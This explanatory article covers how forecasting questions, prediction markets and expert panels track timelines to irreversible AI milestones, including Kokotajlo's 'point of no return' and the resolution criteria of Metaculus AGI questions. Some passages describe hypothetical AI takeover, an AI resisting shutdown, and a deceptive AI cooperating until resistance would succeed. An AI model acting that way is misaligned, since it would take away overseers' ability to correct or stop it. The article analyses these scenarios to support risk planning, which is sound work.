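# Using forecasting questions to track timelines to irreversible AI milestones

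## What forecasting questions are and why people ask them about AI

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. People have long asked crowds and experts such questions about elections, wars and epidemics, and many now ask them about artificial intelligence. Some concern irreversible milestones, meaning events after which people could no longer undo or redirect what AI does to the world, for instance because they had lost control of AI.

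People ask forecasting questions about AI to help them make practical decisions. A safety researcher choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one needs some idea of how long there is to act before a point of no return, the time after which a given group can no longer substantially change the outcome. So does a legislator drafting a licensing law, or a student deciding whether to finish a doctorate first. They can't estimate this from past cases, the way insurers do with house fires, because as far as anyone knows there have been no irreversible AI events.

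People's judgments of catastrophic risk vary widely. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, contrasts two sets of estimates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Experts, by contrast, gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. These estimates cover different events and different periods, so it is hard to tell how much the people behind them disagree. A forecasting question sets the event and the date before anyone gives an estimate, so the answers can be compared.

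### From opening to resolution

The detailed rules published by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, illustrate how a forecasting question works. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the proposals. Forecasters can start entering probabilities on the open date and can revise or withdraw them until the close date. At the resolution date, or earlier if the event happens first, someone declares the answer.

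The most important part of a forecasting question is its resolution criteria, the written rules about which facts, sources and dates settle it. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?", and it suggests asking instead what the country's score will be in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. People can agree on what that score is, but it may not measure what the person asking wanted to know. Questions about AI constantly involve the same trade-off.

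The resolver is the person or group that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, this is an administrator or, for a few especially important questions, a named person or council. Instead of yes or no, Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question is flawed, for example because one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Forecasters receive no score in either case. One flawed question asked whether Facebook would, before 2026, add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, but it emerged that Facebook had done so before the question opened.

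### Four forms of question

The simplest forecasting question is whether something will happen by a given date. For example, in June 2026, 59 forecasters on Metaculus together gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass legislation before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models.

In a date question, forecasters predict when an event will happen. For example, about 1,900 people had forecast when somebody would first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. Their combined median was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. Each forecaster spreads probability across the years and can usually put some of it past the end of the scale. That portion needs attention because it covers both "later" and "never".

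The answer to a quantity question is a number. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each expert gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, setting the low one so that they saw a one-in-four chance of the true share falling below it. The median middle estimate was 18%, and the median low estimate was 9%.

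Conditional questions are about what happens if another event occurs first. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. On Metaculus, forecasters give one probability for the case where the first event happens and another for the case where it does not, and the platform annuls the forecast whose condition was not met. For AI milestones, the interesting forecast may therefore never be scored.

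Organisers can also combine forms. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most of its panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Someone who held exactly those two views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so it would be misleading to report the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

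### Where the numbers come from

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. Its headline figure, the community prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. If three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, the plain median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the third person drops to 1%. A single extreme forecast therefore has little influence, even if it turns out to be right. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters don't stake money. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash, such as the $5,000 in prizes for the platform's current tournament, the Metaculus Cup. They also choose which questions to answer. Some 1,900 people had forecast the arrival of general AI, while only nine had forecast whether the two top AI companies' revenue would pass a trillion dollars a year, yet the two community predictions look equally reliable on the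 page.

Prediction markets work through prices instead. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely has a reason to sell. The price settles where buyers and sellers balance, and observers read it as a probability. Traders with more money or more confidence move the price further, whereas Metaculus includes every user's latest forecast in its median, regardless of how much the user would bet on it. People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Manifold uses a play currency, which lowers the stakes but lets hobbyists open markets on almost anything, including AI scenarios that no real-money exchange would list.

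In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that real-money prediction markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry within a year. Some of the traders are now AI systems, and one startup founder told Alexander that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. On Metaculus, people instead state probabilities and somebody combines them, which forecasting researchers tend to call a prediction poll. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared prediction polls with markets using small crowds of elite forecasters.

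The last kind of venue is the invited panel, where the organisers choose who answers. Two of these panels matter a great deal for AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs both.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. The others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, worked through them in teams and wrote out their reasons. They competed for prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. The organisers hoped that participants with opposing views would persuade each other, but mostly this did not happen.

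Few people would give up months for such an exercise, and this affects who is in the sample. Readers commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

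The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, is closer to a standing survey. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. About once a month, participants answer five or six questions and explain their reasons in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changed their mind. LEAP has its own selection problem, because 28% of those who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and staff of the top AI companies were under-represented. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, and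 the aggregate results barely changed. That is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

AI systems now forecast alongside people in several of these places. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Metaculus still excludes bots from its community prediction by default. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, has a dashboard of catastrophic risk estimates that come entirely from AI models.

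### Calibration and the Brier score

One way to judge a forecaster is by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, nobody can tell whether a single forecast of 10% was calibrated. Large collections exist for ordinary topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched event rates but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

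The Brier score grades an individual forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann note that the original studies of superforecasters identified them as the top 2% of participants by Brier score.

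The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states some other number f. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.09 if they say 10%, 0.10 if they say 20% and 0.25 if they say 50%.

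Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and plausible-looking rules often lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, with higher being better. A forecaster who knows that a fair die has about a 17% chance of showing a six would score 0.72 on average by saying 17%, but 0.80 by saying 5%. The rule therefore rewards people for understating the probability of unlikely events, which makes it a poor choice for forecasts of rare disasters.

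Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The choice of rule matters for very unlikely events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, nearly the same despite the tenfold disagreement. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

A useful forecaster needs to be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, as well as being calibrated. Imagine 100 questions, of which 50 turn out yes. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 90% on half of them, of which 45 happen, and 10% on the other half, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates likely events from unlikely ones. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.09. Somebody planning around AI needs this skill at least as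 much as calibration, because they are trying to find out whether the dangerous decade is this one or a later one.

### Why irreversible milestones are a hard case

Unlike an election, which has a certified winner, loss of control over AI comes in degrees, and the wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In Hadshar's account of the XPT, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass four specified tests, by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The survey offered no prizes for accuracy, so carelessness may explain some of the gap, but the change in definition probably explains much of it.

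Even a well-defined milestone might pass unnoticed. Whether a point of no return has passed depends on what people could still have done, which newspapers and statistical agencies don't report. Governments might keep passing laws and companies might keep issuing updates for years after these actions had stopped making a difference. Question writers therefore ask about visible events that they hope accompany the milestone, but a forecaster can predict such an event correctly and still be wrong about the milestone.

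Long-range forecasts also take years to check, whereas weather forecasters learn how they did the next morning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known outcomes, and the next wave resolves in 2030. The forecasts of extinction run to 2100, and if extinction happens, no one will be around to score them.

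## Choosing which event counts as the point of no return

The day of AI takeover, when AI systems control the world politically and people take orders from them, is probably too late to serve as a deadline for planning. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that planners should care instead about the point of no return, which he defined as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before a visible takeover. Suppose a student's training becomes useful in 2034, the point of no return comes in 2031, and AI takes control in 2038. The student would be ready four years before the takeover but three years too late to reduce the risk significantly.

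Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AGI but keeps it confined because nobody knows how to align it, or make its goals match what people want. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The only defence against their systems would be another unaligned AGI. The AI might need years to conquer the world, but people already have no good options.

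In another example, only weak, narrow AI systems exist, and they are spread throughout the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques do, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

Kokotajlo also imagines AI that is good at persuasion and not much else. Powerful factions use it so effectively that public debate breaks down, and nobody can get governments or AI companies to take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about it start fighting among themselves or get worse at telling good plans from bad ones. A forecaster waiting for superhuman AGI would miss this point of no return, because it could pass before any such system exists.

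Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" for any existential risk. With climate change, for example, the worst effects may arrive long after the emissions that made them unavoidable. Kokotajlo later added that AI forecasts should cover only points of no return that AI causes. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider nuclear war and pandemics, but those need separate forecasts.

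### Why not use economic growth or AGI?

World economic output is a tempting substitute because economists already measure it, and two influential definitions rely on it. The AI timelines researcher Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, from about 3% a year today to about 30%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

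In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects that faster growth and people's loss of influence are separate effects of better AI. Each requires certain abilities, which may arrive at different times and take different amounts of time to have their effect. Growth is a good guide to the point of no return only if both effects happen at about the same time, and there is no strong reason to expect that. For example, if both sets of abilities arrived in 2030, people might lose their influence in 2031 but growth might not speed up until 2035, four years after the point of no return.

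Kokotajlo gives several reasons why faster economic growth might come later than the point of no return. Speeding up the whole economy means automating a great many jobs, so the AI has to be cheaper than human workers. An AI that secretly directed a political faction could be worth running even if it cost a million dollars a day. Growth also has to wait while people design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Taking power can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves, so it would add little to trade. And an unaligned AI might only need to neutralise its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. It could do so by supporting the officials and experts who already thought the existing safeguards were good enough.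 Many more prominent people now warn about AI risk, so this route looks harder than it did then.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear whose culture and institutions would spread, and other peoples could do little about it. But world output was still roughly on its trend since antiquity. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so an observer watching only for faster growth would have recognized the point of no return at least 150 years late.

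Kokotajlo concedes that the analogy is far from perfect, and that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. Subtracting a few years from a growth forecast to date the point of no return would therefore be a mistake. If he is right, a forecast of early or late growth is only weak evidence about when the point of no return will come.

Other popular targets have different problems. "AGI" has no agreed meaning, and a narrow system for persuasion could do the damage people worry about without being general. The Metaculus question on general AI has detailed rules, but it resolves on the date of a public announcement, and people might lose their influence before or after that. Another definition of transformative AI is AI that precipitates a change as big as the industrial revolution. If this year's systems would bring about such a change in ten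 years without further progress, and next year's systems would do it in one, it is unclear which of them counts. A stricter target is the time when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is fairly clear, but it probably comes after most of the decisions that people want the forecasts to inform.

These targets are easier to define than the point of no return, and some are much easier to observe. Kokotajlo would still rather start with a definition that captures what people care about and work hard to make it precise than settle for a precise one that doesn't. However, it may be impossible to make his own definition precise without changing it.

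### The ball and the net

In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Zack Davis objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it is a fact about somebody's plans. He gives the example of a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes impossible to stop depends on what someone would use to stop it.

Suppose they have a net. The ball starts from rest and gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t* kg·m/s. If the net can stop a ball with momentum up to *X*, the last moment at which it works is

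*t* = *X* / 9.8 seconds.

Davis describes the net's limit as a force, but the calculation works for momentum. A net with a limit of 19.6 allows two seconds of falling, and one with a limit of 39.2 allows four. The point of no return depends on which net someone buys, so they can't use it to work out how strong a net they need.

People who use AI timelines to choose between projects are in a similar position. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that outreach to high school and college students looks much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if timelines are short, because over a longer period their valuations may crash or competitors may overtake them. So it can be too late to recruit students while there is still plenty of time to influence a company.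 The time needed to prepare also matters. If the stronger net takes three seconds to unfold, its owner has to start within one second of the drop.

Davis also argued that people concerned about AI lose influence continuously, a possibility he thought the original post treated as an afterthought. In his view, they lost a little when OpenAI launched, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and even when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A pessimist should therefore think that most of the loss has already happened. Davis added that a future historian could record exactly when nanobots took the Earth apart, but could not give an exact time when people lost the ability to prevent it.

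Kokotajlo largely agreed about the ball. He replied that he had always defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a person or group with some influence that could shrink drastically. He also said that he measures the loss from the influence people have now. Even if they had much more five years ago, the point of no return is when most of what remains is lost, so by definition it can't already have passed.

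This reply deals with the ancient Greeks, but it makes forecasts hard to compare over time. Suppose a group's influence stood at 100 in 2020 and 40 in 2026, and will fall to 15 in 2029 and 5 in 2033. Suppose also that the point of no return comes when the group has less than a fifth of the influence it had when someone asked the question. For a person asking in 2020, the threshold is 20, which the group falls below by 2029. For a person asking in 2026, the threshold is 8, which the group falls below only between 2029 and 2033. The two forecasts can differ by several years even though both people foresee the same decline. If an organiser repeated the question every year without fixing a starting date, the forecast dates could drift later and be mistaken for good news.

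A gradual change can still be given a date if people agree on a threshold, as doctors do when they diagnose diabetes from blood sugar, which varies continuously. But Davis's objection does rule out a single date that holds for everyone. Another commenter pointed out that without some limit on which actions count as possible, there would be practically no point of no return, since somebody could always happen to type out the code for a safe superintelligence. The actions that count therefore have to be ones the group could realistically take.

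Kokotajlo proposed a replacement for the concept in September 2022, but the phrase and the practical advice behind it are still in use. That advice, which holds despite Davis's criticism, is that people's options will probably shrink well before any AI takes over, and that plans assuming otherwise are likely to fail.

### Hard and soft points of no return

The most commonly discussed way to stop AI is to switch it off. A distinction introduced in 2025 separates two ways of losing that option. At a hard point of no return, AI systems are powerful enough to prevent people from turning them off. At a soft point, people could still turn the systems off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their own romantic relationships depend on them. Proponents of the distinction think the soft point is likely to come first and is about as difficult to recover from.

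GPT-4o is a mild example of the soft kind. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying customers because some users had grown very fond of it and missed it. This was only one company reversing a decision about one product, and OpenAI could still turn the model off at any time.

The main objection to the soft point is that political will can return. If AI wrecked the labour market and the state did little to help, voters might elect a party that promised to shut AI down. An authoritarian leader could become convinced of the danger and order a halt. It seems strange to call something a point of no return if an election could undo it. Supporters answer that they mean something stronger than a lack of interest in regulation. They mean that AI and the interests around it have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left.

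That answer makes the soft point irreversible but very hard to observe. From outside, a government that doesn't currently want to restrain AI looks much the same as one that never could want to. The difference might become visible only after a disaster that ought to have changed people's minds.

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, the will might not return because people lose leverage as AI takes over their work. States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed them as workers and customers. Ordinary people therefore have leverage, because they can strike, refuse orders or take their money elsewhere. As AI replaces them in these roles, rulers and managers have less reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, because each company and government adopts AI for its usefulness, and any that refuses falls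 behind its competitors.

People would still have votes, property and courts, so the strength of this argument depends on whether legal rights can survive without economic leverage. Oil states are a common comparison because their rulers can fund the government without taxing most of the population, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI resembles oil in this respect, the condition of a country's institutions when AI arrives could matter more than how much of the work AI does, and a forecaster who tracked only automation would be badly wrong about some countries.

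### Defining the point in five parts

Davis's ball and the argument about political will suggest that a definition of a point of no return needs to specify five things:

- the actor who might reverse course
- the means they would use
- the most they would be willing to pay
- how quickly the means must work
- what the actor would lose the ability to do.

For example, the actor could be the US federal government, which might lose the ability to stop the most capable AI systems in the country. It would stop them by ordering data centres to cut the power. Suppose it would accept a loss of up to 1% of a year's national output and needs the systems off within a week. The point of no return is then the first day after which such an order would probably fail, either because the systems would keep running or because stopping them would cost too much.

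Each of these choices can change the date. If the government would accept losing 5% of output, the date could be years later, because more businesses could come to depend on AI before a shutdown would cause a larger loss than that. A small country that hosts none of the data centres may never have had the ability to shut them down. If the government had a day instead of a week to complete the shutdown, it might already be too late, since officials would first have to find every relevant data centre.

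The five parts also clarify the difference between hard and soft points. At a soft point, the means still work but the actor is unwilling to accept the consequences of using them, whereas at a hard point they no longer work at all. Predicting that the soft point will come first therefore means predicting that dependence will grow faster than AI's ability to resist, and forecasters can at least look for evidence about that.

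People can also create new ways to reverse AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) outlines Kokotajlo's proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. One of its principles is that progress should be reversible. If the deal broke down, computing capacity built since it began would be destroyed, for instance through kill switches controlled by the rival country. Kokotajlo would also spread AI widely among companies and countries so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead.

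A forecast of the point of no return is therefore partly a forecast of politics. In Rodriguez and Cox's account of the same interview, recorded in July 2026, Luisa Rodriguez asks what a US president facing this choice in 2028 or 2029 should do. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because he thinks Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress. Someone who thinks such a deal is likely should put the point of no return later than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about the technology.

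### Comparing four candidates

The table compares four events that people might ask about. The ratings are rough judgements, and each would change with the actor and the means.

| Candidate event | Is it irreversible? | Could people observe it? | How much warning would it give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Completely | Yes, but no one would be left to record it | None, because the chance to act ends earlier |
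| Loss of the ability to shut AI systems down | Mostly, for a given actor and means | Poorly, unless someone tests it | Unknown, and possibly very little |
| Automated AI research | Not by itself | Partly, and mainly inside AI companies | Probably the most useful warning of the four |
| Entrenched dependence on AI | Disputed | Its growth, yes; the threshold, no | Perhaps years, without a clear alarm |

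No candidate event does well on every criterion. Losing the ability to shut AI systems down is closest to what most people mean by a point of no return, while automated AI research is more useful as a warning. It makes sense to ask about both and keep the answers separate.

Kokotajlo suggests judging how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the first major potential point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether many people are worried, whether progress is spread across many projects, and how strange and fast-changing the world has become. Two years in which people see several alarming failures and take them seriously could provide more warning than five years without such failures.

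Extinction is the most clearly irreversible event but the least useful for dating the point of no return. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AGI, people run out of options while everyone is still alive, and the AGI's conquest may take years. A forecast of extinction in 2045 could therefore be consistent with a point of no return in 2044 or in 2030. Humans could also die out for reasons unrelated to AI, so a question about extinction has to specify the cause.

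The ability to shut AI systems down is hard to observe because people rarely use it. An AI system that could resist might have good reason to cooperate until resistance was sure to succeed, so a long record of obedience is weak evidence that people could still shut it down. People also have to realise that something is wrong before they try to shut a system down, and a sufficiently deceptive system could keep them from realising it. Drills would help, because if a government regularly ordered data centres to shut down and measured how long they took, a failed drill would be an observable event that forecasters could predict. A successful drill would be less informative, since a system might behave differently when the shutdown was permanent.

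Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, is reversible in principle, because a company can stop using these systems and a government can restrict the computing power they run on. Rodriguez and Cox's list of policies includes a rule that would reserve 80% of computing power for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. The danger is that automation leaves too little time for every other response. If AI research sped up tenfold and legislation did not, AI would make what used to be twenty years of progress in the two years it took to pass a law. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which research tools improve so quickly that, by the time one generation of AI has begun to speed up the economy, its successors include a system that can end people's influence.

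Kokotajlo's proposed deal would ban rapid progress of this kind, with the aim of reaching superintelligence around 2040 instead of within a few years. AI already does part of the work of AI research, so a question about automation has to specify how much automation counts. Question writers could ask when AI will do most of the work, or when progress would continue at the same speed without human researchers. Companies can measure AI's share of the work from their own records, but testing whether progress would stay as fast without human researchers would require an experiment that no company is likely to run.

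The LEAP panel's question about the share of work hours that AI assists measures use rather than entrenched dependence. An office might use AI all day and still be able to manage without it tomorrow. Dependence can also exist where use is light, as in a hospital that uses AI for a single task but has no one left who can do that task by hand. A better measure would be how much work stops when a large AI service goes down for an afternoon, and how long people take to find another way of doing it. Even that would understate dependence if people could cope without AI for an afternoon but not for a year.

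## Writing criteria that settle the question

A forecasting question needs rules for deciding whether the event has happened, possibly decades later and with forecasters' money or reputations at stake. Two long-running Metaculus questions about general AI show how hard such rules are to write. Both resolve on short lists of tests that their writers chose in the early 2020s, though people often quote the questions as forecasts of AGI.

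### Two lists of tests

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would announce a single "unified" system that could do four things, all easy for a typical college graduate:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with hidden humans and machines and try to tell them apart, at the level of the silver Loebner Prize (an award in a chatbot contest last held in 2019)
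- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which readers need common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

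"Unified" means the system can, for example, explain its SAT answers or report on its progress through the game. This requirement rules out a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test.

The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria. Again a single system has to do everything:

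- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try hard to expose it
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions
- average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice exam compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

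### What the criteria have to cover

Criteria need to specify which date counts. The stricter question resolves on the date a talk, press release, paper or other public report first describes the system. If a company built it in secret in 2029 and revealed it in 2031, the answer would be 2031, even though someone planning around AI might care more about 2029.

Question writers also choose whether the event must happen or only become possible. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between Paul Christiano, who gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky's estimate was for "the technical capability existing", which could be true even if nobody entered an AI in the contest. The market resolves to yes if either of them acknowledges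 that an AI has succeeded. Manifold also changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025", because some people read "by 2025" as "before 2025 begins".

Questions about what is possible are harder to settle. One Metaculus question about AI that designs AI resolves when an AI exists that "could (if it chose to!)" build a programming system able to write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some commenters think any modern coding model can already do this with public data and standard methods. Others think "from scratch" means inventing a new design.

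A numerical threshold is ambiguous unless the question specifies the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, each obtained with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. A question about whether any model would exceed 90% would therefore have had two defensible answers.

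Words like "reliably" cause similar trouble. A later Metaculus question about the Turing test instead uses the rule that an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI would pass if half the judges rated it as more human than at least one of them.

Three kinds of evidence can settle the stricter question. Somebody can demonstrate a system that passes all the tests, its developers can make a confident and credible statement that it would pass, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The committee also serves as a fallback if nobody runs the tests. Sources that a question links to can also disappear. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes a copy of the question from March 2026, in which the link to the model car's assembly guide leads to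 an archived version of the manufacturer's page. Question writers can prepare for this by naming a second source or the person who will choose one.

The criteria also need a rule for partial successes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model, not GPT-6 Astra, produced the proof OpenAI put forward for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Astra helped check it. Anyone adding up a company's achievements could easily credit one system with the work of two, which is why both Metaculus questions require a unified system.

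Even a deadline can confuse people, as Manifold's *AGI When?* shows. Traders bet on individual years up to 2049. One of them bet everything on "after 2025", then wondered whether they would lose the money if AGI came in 2051. Other traders explained that 2049 stood for "2049 or later". The site's headline figure was a mean, so it depended on which year that last option represented. At one point the headline figure was 2031, even though traders had put 62% on the years 2025 to 2029.

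### Why the weakly general date moved later

In July 2023, the median forecast for the weakly general AI question was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, according to Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The median has since moved later.

| Date of reading | Weakly general: median | Months ahead | Stricter question: median | Source |
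|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 | | Lifeboat |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 22 | | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 19 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 | Metaculus |

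Both questions were still open on 20 June 2026. Between July 2025 and that date, the median forecast for the weakly general AI question moved later by almost 14 months, even though AI progress wasn't slowing down. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everybody had expected too little.

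The passing of time is enough to explain the shift. In July 2025 the community prediction put 25% of the probability before 28 December 2025, 50% before 2 May 2027 and 75% before 9 May 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 34% of it fell before 20 June 2026. A forecaster with this view who learned only that the question was still open on that day would drop the 34% and rescale the remaining 66%. Half of 66% is 33%, so the new median would be the date by which the original forecast had reached 34% + 33% = 67%, which is in May 2029. If the probability instead thins out towards later years, the new median is slightly earlier, around the start of 2029.

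The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. Although the median had moved later, it was still earlier than elapsed time alone would imply, so forecasters had come to expect faster AI progress.

The stricter question's median, by contrast, rose by more than three years between February and October 2025, and elapsed time probably explains only part of that. Some forecasters must have become more doubtful about the tests, perhaps about the robot, or new forecasters must have been more doubtful than the old ones.

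The weakly general question hadn't resolved after years of rapid progress, and one popular explanation is that nobody runs obsolete tests on current models. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) covers a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who reported in February 2026 that only the question's Atari game requirement remained. By his count, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

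However, those are three models, and the question requires a single model. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is also a problem, because companies train on huge collections of text and rarely disclose what is in them. A strict resolver could therefore refuse to count tests that most people think AI passed years ago.

In whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, the tester built a simplified platform game to see how close Operator, an early OpenAI agent that could use a web browser, was to meeting the game criterion. Operator corrected its mistakes, tried new strategies and eventually won, after the tester explained that it was climbing a ladder even though it couldn't see itself move. The tester thought the Metaculus question was already "resolved in spirit", but found that the real game's visual and motor demands were far beyond Operator. The criterion was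 therefore probably both untested and unmet at that time.

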